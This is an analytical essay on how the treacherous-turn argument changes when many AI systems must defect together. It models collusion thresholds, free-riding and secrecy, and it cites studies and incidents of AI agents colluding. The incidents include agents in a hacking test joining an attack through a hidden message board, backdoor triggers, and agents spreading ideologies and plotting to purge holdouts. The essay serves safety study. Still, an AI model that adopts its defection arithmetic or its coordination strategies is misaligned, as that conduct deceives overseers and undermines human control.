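# The treacherous turn when no single AI can win alone

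## The original argument and its assumption of a single decision

The treacherous turn is a scenario in which an AI cooperates with humans while it is too weak to win against them, then acts against them once it expects to succeed. Nick Bostrom named the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), and it has become a standard reason to doubt that good behaviour in testing shows an advanced AI is safe. Bostrom wrote about one system making one decision. It is much less clear whether and how the argument applies if no single AI can win alone and success would require many AIs to act together.

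An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its developers or users intended. "Aims" here means only the outcomes that a system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything. An AI defects when it acts against the humans it should be serving.

### The argument in six premises

Bostrom leads up to the idea with a story. AI systems gradually take over the driving of cars and trains and the running of military drones. Some fail badly, as when a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond with smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real statistics that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong several times. Then a research group builds a general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so the researchers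 let it out, and they die as a result. In Bostrom's summary, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

Bostrom does not number the steps, but they come apart fairly cleanly:

1. The AI is misaligned.
2. It understands its situation: humans are watching it, and they can retrain it or shut it down.
3. While it is weak, behaving well serves its aims better than defecting would.
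4. Its good behaviour during that period is therefore poor evidence that its aims are good.
5. At some point it becomes strong enough to win, and it can tell that it has.
6. It then defects, without warning.

The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers post their work, gives two reasons why a weak AI with bad aims would behave well. It cannot take what it wants by force, so it gets more through trade and cooperation. It also cannot stop its operators from switching it off or changing its goals, so it benefits from looking friendly. Once the AI is capable enough, neither reason applies, so the best way to pursue its aims changes even if the aims stay the same.

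Suppose an AI values winning at W, a failed attempt at L and continued cooperation at C, and puts its chance of winning at p. Striking now is better than cooperating permanently when pW + (1 − p)L is larger than C, which happens when p exceeds (C − L)/(W − L). With W = 100, C = 20 and L = 0, the break-even chance is 20%. But an AI whose chances are improving should wait for a much higher chance, so it may keep cooperating well after an attempt first becomes worth making. If its chance is 30% today and it expects 90% in a year, striking today is worth 30 and waiting is worth about 90, less an allowance for the risk that someone discovers its intentions or replaces it in the meantime.

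The premise about evidence has the widest consequences. Suppose testers start with a 10% suspicion that a system is misaligned and run ten independent tests, each of which an aligned system passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned system has a 50% chance of failing each one, ten passes cut the suspicion to about one in 8,000. If a misaligned system knows what the tests are for and passes each one 98% of the time, ten passes leave the suspicion at about 9%, so the testers learn almost nothing.

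Bostrom supposes that the AI could hide its growing abilities, fail the harder tests on purpose, and adjust its own thinking if it believes that programmers are inspecting it. He allows one brief opening, when the AI first conceives of deceiving anyone and has not yet covered its tracks, and then explains how quickly that opening could close. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher suspects that this kind of reasoning proves too much. He points out that, on this view, an AI already in use might be biding its time (his examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson), and no amount of good conduct could prove that it wasn't. He compares this to David Hume's point that past sunrises never prove there will be another, which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. Danaher concludes that either Bostrom should revise the idea,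 or people should be far more alarmed than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether.

This is a good objection to the claim that no test could ever count as evidence. It is weaker against the six premises, which give a reason to discount good behaviour only in a system that can see how behaving well benefits it, and Watson could not. It is harder to say whether a capable AI could disguise its inner workings as well as its conduct. In the passages Danaher quotes, Bostrom asserts that it could more than he argues for it.

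Bostrom warns against reading the scenario too narrowly, and two of his variations matter here. In one, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. It pleases the sponsor by doing good work until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better. The AI was not being deceptive in the early years, because nobody, including the AI, had noticed the conflict of aims that was there from the start. In the other variation, an AI expects that if its programmers terminate it, they will build a successor with similar goals. It therefore malfunctions in a reassuring way, which teaches the engineers the wrong lesson and leads them to trust the next system more. This is the closest Bostrom's passage comes to cooperation between AIs. It works because he assumes that the two AIs have much the same aims, and only the successor has to win.

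### What the argument treats as single

Several of the premises assume a single AI deciding and acting alone. It has one set of aims, so it has no allies with other priorities to satisfy or persuade. It alone judges when to strike. The arithmetic above contains a single probability, p, the AI's estimate of its own chances, and the AI never has to consider whether anyone else will join in. It is also strong enough to win by itself, so its own strength determines the outcome.

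The argument also assumes, less obviously, that only one AI has to keep the secret. The AI that Bostrom imagines plots inside its own mind, behind some process that looks innocuous. It sends no message that a human could intercept, and it has no confidant who might give it away.

The premises about understanding the situation and about the weakness of behavioural evidence can each be true of a single system or of every system in a group, considered individually. The assumption that there is only one AI matters most for the claims that the AI can win and that it then acts. Those claims need reworking if an attempt has a threshold, a minimum number of systems that must defect together for it to succeed.

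### Strong enough to win

Bostrom's argument needs an AI strong enough to have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that an AI project would need a large enough lead in capability over everyone else to get one. In past technological races the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast capability is growing. If it doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable than the runner-up. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

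The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, doubts that such a gap would open. He argues that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it will normally sell or lease its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano calls conceivable but unlikely. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that whoever held a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors. This does not quite contradict Christiano, because Bourgon assumes a gap that Christiano doubts one project would open.

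*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that world domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy. An AI that did not need to rule, or even survive, to achieve its aims could find an attempt worthwhile with much less power.

### One dominant AI or many

If one AI pulls far enough ahead, it may be able to keep any rival from catching up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future that a single superintelligent AI shapes unipolar, and one that several shape multipolar. In their simplest model, the first power-seeking AI attacks every potential rival as soon as it can. The result depends on how long the attack takes to prepare (A), how long a defence takes (D), and how far the second AI lags behind the first (L). The first AI ends up alone when A is less than L + D. Their sample figures can be read as days. If an attack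 takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the rival is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the attack is ready before the rival can begin a defence. In this model, "multipolar" means that the second AI has survived the first one's attack, which does not determine how the survivors will treat humans.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the multipolar outcome is safer. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner has a 90% chance of being misaligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side, and humans can try to join a coalition.

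There is more middle ground between these two pictures than the labels suggest. Bostrom calls the one-power outcome a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can contain many independent agents. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a population of separate individuals who had all come to hold the same basic values. A world with millions of AIs could therefore still have one power at the top. At the other extreme is the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of comprehensive AI services, in which advanced AI consists of many bounded, task-focused services, with no single agent that has goals of its own.

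### What counts as one AI

AI in late 2026 does not look much like the lone system in the sandbox. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and each model family, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs as a very large number of simultaneous copies, called instances. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but each has its own instructions and its own record of the task. Many work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and often work together. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents split a goal into tasks, claim work from a shared list and message one another directly, generally under a lead agent. In one project, sixteen Claude agents built a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C.

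Companies also use agents to check other agents. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that one developer, at an event for firms that run very large numbers of agents, recommended pairing an agent that writes a specification with a second that only criticises it. The same developer had found that code reviewers with no knowledge of the earlier discussion regularly spotted options that the original agent had missed. Such a reviewer is a simple monitor, an AI system whose job is to check the behaviour or output of other AI systems.

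"The AI" in the argument could mean a model, an instance or a team. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits "an internal OpenAI system", while TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems...* (2026) credits the agents. Neither description is wrong, and the number of AIs that produced the proof can be one or 10,000, depending on what counts as one AI.

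Researchers have reasons to treat a team of AIs as a single thing. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the performance of such teams follows laws computer scientists had already worked out for networks of cooperating machines. But a team also differs from a single larger mind. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from the available experiments that extra agents add a lot of speed but much less intelligence, and that gains on the hardest problems shrink quickly as the number of agents grows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

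The argument depends on what counts as one AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for safety in numbers assumes that each AI is a separate draw, with its own 10% chance of good aims, but ten thousand instances of one model are much closer to a single draw. An AI's strength depends just as much on what is counted. Grace observes that all the instances of a program combined could be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people control them and they do not act as a unit.

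In Bostrom's story, a single machine has the aims, judges when to strike and is strong enough to win. In 2026 these are divided between a model and its instances. If an AI's aims come from training, the model's instances mostly share them, though different instructions can lead two instances to pursue different aims. A particular instance has to judge when to strike, but it sees only its own task and may stop running when that task ends. Winning, if it is possible at all, would take a large number of instances acting at once.

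## What changes when success needs many systems

Suppose that N AI systems are in use, and that an attempt against humans succeeds only if at least k of them defect together. Bostrom's scenario is the case where k is 1. At higher thresholds his argument needs extra premises, and a version for many systems might go like this:

1. At least k of the N systems are misaligned, and their aims are close enough that the same attempt would suit them all.
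2. Each of these systems understands its situation, including the fact that it needs the others.
3. While an attempt would fail, behaving well serves each system's aims better than defecting would.
4. Good behaviour during that period is therefore poor evidence that the systems' aims are good.
5. At some point k of the systems could win by acting together, and each expects enough of the others to act.
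6. They all act within the same short period.
7. Until then, none of them gives the plan away.

### Which premises survive

The claim that weak systems behave well still holds. It also covers more cases, because a very capable system that can't win alone has a reason to behave well as long as it doubts that others would join it.

The claim about evidence also holds here, and testing becomes harder. Testers can lead a system to believe that nobody is watching and see whether it misbehaves. But a misaligned system that needs k − 1 allies would not misbehave even if it believed this, because acting alone would fail. Testers do gain one advantage, which is that systems that have to communicate leave messages a human might find, whereas Bostrom's AI kept its plotting to itself.

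The chance that enough systems are misaligned depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose three of five systems must defect, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, at least three are misaligned about 0.9% of the time. If each chance is 90% instead, the figure is over 99%. If the five are copies of one model, they are probably all misaligned or all aligned, so the chance that at least three are misaligned stays at about 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

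This complicates Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for safety in numbers. In their example, a tenth of the AIs are aligned, so the misaligned ones can meet any threshold up to 90% of the population. They write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AIs is aligned. A tenth is a critical mass only if an attempt needs nearly every AI, or if the aligned ones do more than abstain, for instance by warning people or fighting back.

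Real systems fall somewhere between independent draws and perfect copies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), expects copies of the same weights to be highly correlated in their alignment. He thinks some correlation also persists across generations of a model and across companies that use similar training techniques. If one company's AI needs help from an AI that another company trained quite differently, the second AI is more likely to have stayed aligned.

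### When joining in pays

Whether a system gains by defecting depends on how likely it is that enough others will defect too. Compared with continuing to cooperate, each defector gains G if at least k systems defect and loses L if fewer do. If q is the chance that at least k − 1 of the others defect, defecting is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when q is greater than L/(G + L).

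This is the break-even rule for Bostrom's single AI, except that each system has to estimate what the others will do rather than estimate its own strength.

Let N be 5 and k be 3, and suppose each of the other four systems defects independently with probability 0.6. The chance that at least two of them do is 0.82. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one gains (L = G), the break-even chance is 0.5 and defecting pays. If failure costs nine times as much (L = 9G), the break-even chance is 0.9 and it doesn't. With the same five systems and the same 0.6, other thresholds give:

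| Threshold k | Chance that enough others defect | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | any |
| 2 | 97% | 38 × G |
| 3 | 82% | 4.6 × G |
| 4 | 48% | 0.9 × G |
| 5 | 13% | 0.15 × G |

The 0.6 was only an assumption. In a real group, the figure would depend on what the systems expect of one another, since each is making the same calculation about the others. With a threshold of three and L = G, defecting is worthwhile for a system that thinks each of the others is more than about 39% likely to defect. Either shared belief confirms itself, because all five defect if they all put the likelihood above that cutoff, and none defects if they all put it lower. Raising the loss to 9G moves the cutoff to about 68%.

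*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this game with language models. Eight agents, all running the same small model, chose at the same time whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, and agents that held back kept what they had. Colluding therefore broke even on average when the chance of success was 50%. The researchers tried thresholds of two, four, six and eight colluders, played three rounds, and showed every agent the results after each one.

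Collusion spread when the threshold was two or four agents. At six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell nearly to zero by the last round. The researchers also trained some agents not to collude. At a threshold of four, this initially cut the collusion rate from 77% to 57% with one training method and to 36% with another, but the rates then climbed again. If each agent colludes independently 36% of the time, any one of them has about a 48% chance of finding the three partners it needs, so even the better method had only brought the group down to roughly the tipping point. These agents could watch an attempt fail, lose little, and try again, but systems trying to take power from humans probably could not.

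The need for partners can hurt attackers even when joint attacks often succeed. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, a 2026 simulation study, placed agents on an eight-by-eight grid and cut a lone attacker's success rate from 25% to 5%, while an attacker with an ally beside the target succeeded 60% of the time. The attacking side did worse than before the change and finished level or ahead in only one of 30 generations. It discovered that attacking in clusters helped, but it could not reliably bring several agents to the same target when nobody could see who was on which side. Agents that can message one another would find this easier to coordinate.

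### Copies that decide alike

Suppose all five systems are copies that always make the same decision. If one defects, the other four do too, so q is 1, which is above L/(G + L) however large the loss. The five copies amount to one stronger system, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether they are strong enough together to win, which is Bostrom's original question.

Copies can share a disposition without sharing every choice, though. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents an evolutionary model in which all instances in a lineage inherit the same probability of acting in an aligned way, but each chooses independently. Five copies that each have a 60% chance of defecting would then be no better off than five strangers with the same chance, and the answer goes back to 0.82. In one of the games that Han and colleagues describe in detail, all eight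 agents ran the same model, but only five colluded before seeing any results. Seven colluded in the next round and all eight in the last.

A copy doesn't have to be certain that the others will match it. Suppose it thinks there is some chance that all five decide alike, and that otherwise the others act independently as before. With L = 9G, q has to exceed 0.9, and independent choice gave only 0.82. A 45% chance of deciding alike is enough to raise q above 0.9.

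### Keeping the plan secret

Every system that knows of a plan can reveal it. If each of n systems independently reports the plan with probability 1%, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.82 for 20 systems, 0.37 for 100, and about 6 in a million for 1,200. Copies that decide as one make a single decision about whether to report, so the chance of silence stays at 0.99 however many copies there are.

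This limits the chance that a large conspiracy among independent systems will succeed. If an attempt needs 100 systems and all of them must know about it beforehand, its chance of success is at most 37%, even if every system that stays silent does its part.

There is now a real case to compare with the figure for 1,200. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the episode, the research organisation METR looked for evidence that any of the 1,200 had tried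 to warn a human and found none. The site quotes three agents that considered doing so.

If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, it would have been almost impossible for none of them to do so. Even at a rate of 0.25%, there would have been at least one warning 95% of the time. So either the true rate was lower still or the agents' choices were far from independent, and one case isn't enough to tell which. But these agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and some of them might have reported a plot to disempower humanity.

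The chance of exposure may also fall as misalignment spreads. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a model in which monitors come from the same AI population they check. If a fraction z of that population is misaligned, the chance of detecting a misaligned system is proportional to 1 − z. Suppose that aligned AIs give up 20% of their resources to help humans, that fully aligned monitors would catch 60% of misaligned AIs, and that an AI loses half its resources when caught. While misaligned AIs are rare, they lose 30% of their resources on average and die out. Once they make up more than a third of the population, they lose less than the 20% that aligned AIs give up, and they take over. Assuming a fixed 1% chance of reporting leaves out this feedback.

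### Systems that let others take the risk

In the cases so far, only the defectors gain from a successful attempt. But a system might also benefit from a takeover it took no part in, for instance if the winners share its goals. Suppose every misaligned system receives G if the attempt succeeds, while only the defectors lose L if it fails. Each system then has an incentive to hold back and let the others take the risk.

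With free-riding, joining brings a system an extra gain only when exactly k − 1 others defect, because its participation decides the outcome only then. It still brings a loss whenever fewer than k − 1 others defect. In the example with five systems and a threshold of three, exactly two of the other four defect 35% of the time, and fewer than two defect 18% of the time. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if L is less than about 1.9 times G. Without free-riding, it would be worthwhile for L up to 4.6 times G.

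The temptation to leave the attempt to others is stronger in a large group if taking part has a downside even when the attempt succeeds. With 1,000 systems, a threshold of 500 and the same 60% willingness, the chance that any particular system's participation decides the outcome is below one in a billion, so almost any downside is enough to deter it. If every system reasons this way, none of them acts. An attempt could still go ahead if exactly 500 systems took part and each knew that the attempt would fail without it, but the systems would first have to settle which 500 would take part.

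Free-riding is not always possible or worthwhile. Copies that decide alike can't do it, because if one holds back they all do. A system that cares only about the outcome, not its own survival or share, has much less to gain by staying out of danger. The winners might also reward only those that helped. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), raises the possibility that misaligned AIs would join a rebellion already under way because they expect to share the spoils.

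The agents on the message board did take risks for one another. Wijk and colleagues describe experiments that could ruin an agent's own task but produced information useful to the rest. In many cases other agents recruited the volunteers, choosing ones with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose. This fits the model fairly well, since an agent with a small L needs less persuading.

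Humans can free-ride too. Lo and Zhao consider people who put effort into identifying which AIs behave well and directing support to them. If everyone benefits equally from the better behaviour that follows, people who skip this work do better than those who do it, and eventually no one does it.

### Models that cannot wait

Bostrom's AI can wait. In the earlier example, striking at once was worth 30 and waiting a year was worth about 90, but the second figure assumes that the AI will still be running by then. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so a model that waits will usually have to leave the attempt to a successor. If waiting is worth 90 when the successor has the same aims and nothing otherwise, waiting is better only if the chance of shared aims is above one in three.

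Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that an early misaligned AI could rely on its successor the way the AI in Bostrom's variation did. The paper calls an AI "early" if it has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI needs a later model to win and to be willing to serve its aims, which might happen in three ways.

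The successor might happen to have similar aims. That wouldn't help an AI that cares about its own fate, and developers can make similar aims less likely by changing the training data between models. The successor might instead reward the AI for having helped it, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand. Or the AI might secretly shape the successor's training, but it would then have to give the successor the aims it intended, which its own developers had failed to do with it, and it would have less feedback than they had.

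Redwood Research therefore suggests that such an AI might do better by making a deal with humans. It could reveal that it is misaligned and say what it knows about secret signals between AIs, in exchange for resources to use for its own aims. Humans have the advantage of already existing, so they can negotiate openly. The main obstacle is that the AI may not be able to trust them to hand over the resources. If such deals became credible, they would also make a member of a conspiracy more likely to report it.

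Replacement makes a treacherous turn even harder when many misaligned systems must be running at the same time. Companies retire their models on different schedules, and each replacement may be aligned or want something different from the model before it. The systems will also disagree about when to act. A model about to be retired has little to lose and may prefer to act now, while a newer one would rather wait. A failed early attempt could expose them both.

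### Acting alone, together or separately

Carlsmith calls power-seeking "unilateral" when one AI is enough and "multilateral" when it takes several. Multilateral power-seeking is "coordinated" if the AIs work together and "uncoordinated" if they go rogue independently. AIs can coordinate in his sense without exchanging messages, by correctly anticipating what the others will do.

The threshold model describes coordinated power-seeking. Carlsmith's example is an AI monitor that recognises another AI's bid for power as a problem and approves it anyway. He says that anyone who predicts such cooperation has to explain why the AIs are able to coordinate, why it is in their interests, and why they would choose it over working with humans who end up with a real share of the power.

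In the uncoordinated case, the leading model at one company goes rogue, people turn to another company's model for help, and that model independently goes rogue too. The break-even rule doesn't apply here, because neither model's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Humans lose control only if the failures come faster than they can deal with them. Suppose three systems each defect on a random day of the year, and humans lose control only if all three defect within the time needed to recover from the first. The chance of losing control is about 2% if recovery takes 30 days and 50% if it takes six months.

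Carlsmith's 2024 essay makes the same distinctions in terms of decisive strategic advantage and ranks them by how hard they are to avoid. People may be able to prevent any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over, but they will probably rely on other powerful AIs to do it, and those AIs might together be strong enough to take over. Cutting off communication could stop them from coordinating, but several could still defect separately within a few days of each other, so Carlsmith considers that danger harder still to avoid.

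Whether a takeover is unilateral or multilateral depends on what counts as one AI, and Carlsmith has used two definitions. In 2024 he tended to treat a set of instances as a single agent if they came from the same lineage and worked towards the same impartial goals. In 2025 he suggested it might be simpler to count each copy of the weights separately. A takeover by a thousand like-minded copies of one model would be unilateral under the first definition and multilateral under the second. He thinks it matters more to track how easily the AIs can coordinate, how much they want to, and how correlated their alignment is.

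### What the model leaves out

The threshold model gives each defector the same gain however many take part. If the defectors have to divide a fixed prize, each gets less as their number grows. In the example with L = G, defecting was worthwhile because q was 0.82, well above the break-even chance of 0.5. If each system could expect only a fifth of the original gain, the break-even chance would be 0.83, just above q, and defecting would no longer be worthwhile. AIs with different aims would also have to bargain over the shares.

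The model also assumes that every system knows the threshold, k. If a system thought k was equally likely to be two, three or four, its chance of finding enough partners would fall from 82% to 76%. Real uncertainty would probably be far greater, since nobody has observed how many AIs it takes to defeat human resistance. Humans take no action in the model, so they can't raise the threshold, switch off a suspect system or offer better terms for cooperation.

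N and k also need not stay fixed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models populations of AI agents that grow by starting new instances or recruiting existing systems, perhaps on computers they have broken into. When the agents depend on cooperation to grow, there can be a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it expands. A group much too small to defeat humans could still be large enough to grow, so its members would not need k − 1 partners before taking their first step.

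## Whether defecting together requires collusion

AI systems can defect together without colluding. They collude when they cooperate against the intentions of the humans in charge, and each acts partly because it expects the others to. One test is whether a system would still have defected if it had expected none of the others to. If so, it wasn't colluding, even if many other systems defected at the same time.

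There are at least five routes to a joint defection, and they ask different things of the systems:

| Route | Aims | What each system must know | Communication | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Close enough to settle on a plan | The plan, and that others will probably keep to it | Needed | Yes |
| Tacit coordination | Close enough that one attempt suits them all | When the others are likely to act | Not needed | Yes |
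| Identical reasoning | The same | Its own situation, and sometimes that it has copies | Not needed | Only if it counts on its copies |
| Common cause | Any; the conflict with humans may be brief | Nothing about the others | Not needed | No |
| Spread between agents | Open to change by what an agent reads | Nothing about the others at first | Needed, but not to agree on a plan | Not at first |

If a common cause, such as a shared flaw, leads many systems to defect together, the argument for a treacherous turn by many systems no longer needs two of its hardest steps. No system has to judge that enough others will act, and there is no plan that one of them could reveal. The systems also can't report a shared flaw if none of them knows they share it.

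### Agreement and the obvious moment

AI systems that defect by explicit agreement exchange messages, decide who will do what, and act because each expects the others to follow through. They need a channel that humans cannot read or do not monitor, and aims similar enough that they can bargain.

Systems can coordinate tacitly, without communicating, if each predicts what the others will do. They might all choose to act at an obvious moment, such as a nationwide power cut, but many moments may seem equally obvious. Suppose three of five systems must act together. If each picks at random from ten equally good moments, a system that acts has about a 5% chance that at least two others will act with it. If one moment stands out so clearly that each of the others is 80% likely to pick it, a system that acts then has a 97% chance. Tacit coordination is still collusion, because each system would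 hold back if it expected the others to, but humans would have no messages to intercept.

### Copies that reason identically

Two copies of a model with the same instructions and the same input will tend to make the same decision. Suppose a copy knows that it can't win alone and that thousands of other copies face the same choice. It may conclude that if it decides to act, they will too. This is a weak form of collusion, since the copy has made no promise to anyone but would not have acted unless it expected others to do the same.

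A copy might also defect without considering the others. If a thousand copies each overestimate their strength and conclude that they can win alone, they will all defect, and together they may be strong enough to win. In that case they succeed without colluding, and only because they all made the same mistake.

Both versions require the copies to be in very similar situations. Models choose their words partly at random, and working agents have different tasks and histories, so different copies will decide close cases differently, as they did in the collusion game described earlier. Identical reasoning better explains choices that a model makes firmly, regardless of the details of its task.

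### A common cause

Defection is correlated when many systems defect at about the same time because of a shared cause, with no agreement among them. The cause might be a flaw that training left in every instance, an event they all encounter, or an event that triggers such a flaw.

Researchers have built triggers of this kind on purpose. Work published through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, produced models whose hidden behaviour switches on when they are shown news headlines from after their training ended. Standard safety training was fairly effective at removing this behaviour. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment that trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model took on the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film. Neither experiment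 shows how often ordinary training leaves a trigger by accident.

If a thousand instances of one model defect after reading the same news, their defection is hard to classify because three different processes could produce it. Suppose a headline announces that the developer will retire the model on Friday. The headline might trigger a flaw that all the instances share from training, which would be a common cause. Each instance might conclude, without considering the others, that it has nothing to lose by defecting. Or each might defect because it expects the others to treat the headline as a signal to defect, which would be tacit coordination.

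Testers could try to distinguish collusion from a common cause by showing the headline to one instance and convincing it that all the others are switched off. If it defects anyway, it isn't relying on partners. A single-instance test can therefore catch defection that has a common cause, but only if the testers happen to include the right trigger. It would miss conspirators who wait until they can act together.

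A shared event matters so much because it can make many instances defect on the same day. Suppose an attempt needs 500 of the thousand instances to defect on one day. If each defects independently on one day in a hundred, about ten will defect on a typical day, and 500 almost never will. If a headline makes each instance 60% likely to defect that day, at least 500 almost always will, but if it makes each 40% likely, that many almost never will. In a group this large, a moderate change in how a model reacts to an event can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success.

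### Christiano's correlated failure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave an early account of how many AI systems could fail at once without planning it together. The second part of the essay starts from training, in which developers search through huge numbers of possible decision procedures and keep the ones that perform well. A procedure that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well, because good performance is how it gains influence. Such systems could therefore spread through the economy by being useful, and society could come to depend on them.

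In Christiano's account, an automated system occasionally fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with money. People fix these small failures, and may do it so well that they never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one. Eventually, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failure worsens the disturbance, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and those fail as well.

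The size of the cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If the average is 0.8, one initial failure leads to a total of about five. If it is 0.95, the total is about 20, and above 1 the cascade may not stop until most of the vulnerable systems have failed.

In this story, some systems break because conditions are unfamiliar, which requires no strategy. Others turn because their incentives have changed. Once humans cannot recover, an influence-seeking system gains more by seizing influence in the aftermath than by continuing to behave. That choice depends partly on what the other systems are doing, so it comes close to tacit coordination even if the systems have never exchanged a message. Christiano doesn't separate the two cases sharply, and says there is no clear line between a system whose measure of success has broken down and one that was never really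 pursuing that measure.

### Sudden turns without a lasting hidden goal

Christiano's influence-seekers want much the same thing before and after the disaster. William Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that a large group could turn suddenly even if no member had a lasting hidden goal. Anderson calls the problem context-dependent misalignment, in which an agent has acceptable aims in most situations but something in its current task or surroundings gives it bad ones. If its copies meet the same conditions, they will probably develop bad aims too.

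Anderson argues that a safety argument can't rest on models lacking a stable aim of undermining human control if agents can acquire a dangerous aim in the middle of a task. This would undermine a common reassurance. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, for example, notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that nobody has shown that models can hold such a stable aim.

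Misalignment that first appears in use may also require less ability. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a deceptive AI has to hide its aims through most of its training and testing. An AI that becomes misaligned only in use has nothing to hide during testing, and its misalignment may depend on conditions that the tests never reproduce.

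Anderson describes two ways such a turn can spread to many agents. In agent-to-agent spread, one agent passes a bad idea or behaviour to others. In environment-to-agent spread, many agents work in the same place, such as an AI company's main code repository, and something there affects all of them. The July 2026 incident fits the first only loosely. Anderson points out that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have brought together misbehaving agents more than it converted new ones.

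### How misbehaviour spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can show whether one agent changes another. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated malicious prompts that copied themselves from agent to agent, like computer viruses. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied something closer to persuasion. They call an idea a mind virus if the agents that adopt it then pass it to others.

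In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them an ideology to spread and let it only send messages. They used another AI to rewrite that agent's instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the ideology best. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

Belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku agents did adopt a harmless devotion to whales, and began writing software to translate whale calls. Converted Gemini agents dropped their assigned work and wrote scripts to preserve the ideology. They often discussed how to convert or "purge" the agents that hadn't joined, so what began as persuasion ended in collusion. They did little damage,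 and went as far as sending commands to the cloud system that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

The second set-up tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files. Ideologies tended to change as agents passed them on. One about American dominance became an observation that AI agents depend on a common type of computer hardware. Messages with an instruction to copy them word for word lasted much better.

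The infection rate also depended on where an agent stored the message. An agent infected its next contact 55% of the time if the message was in a file that loaded automatically at the start of every session, and 17% of the time if it was in some other file. The number of carriers keeps growing if each one infects more than one other agent on average, which would take two contacts per carrier at the higher rate and six at the lower one.

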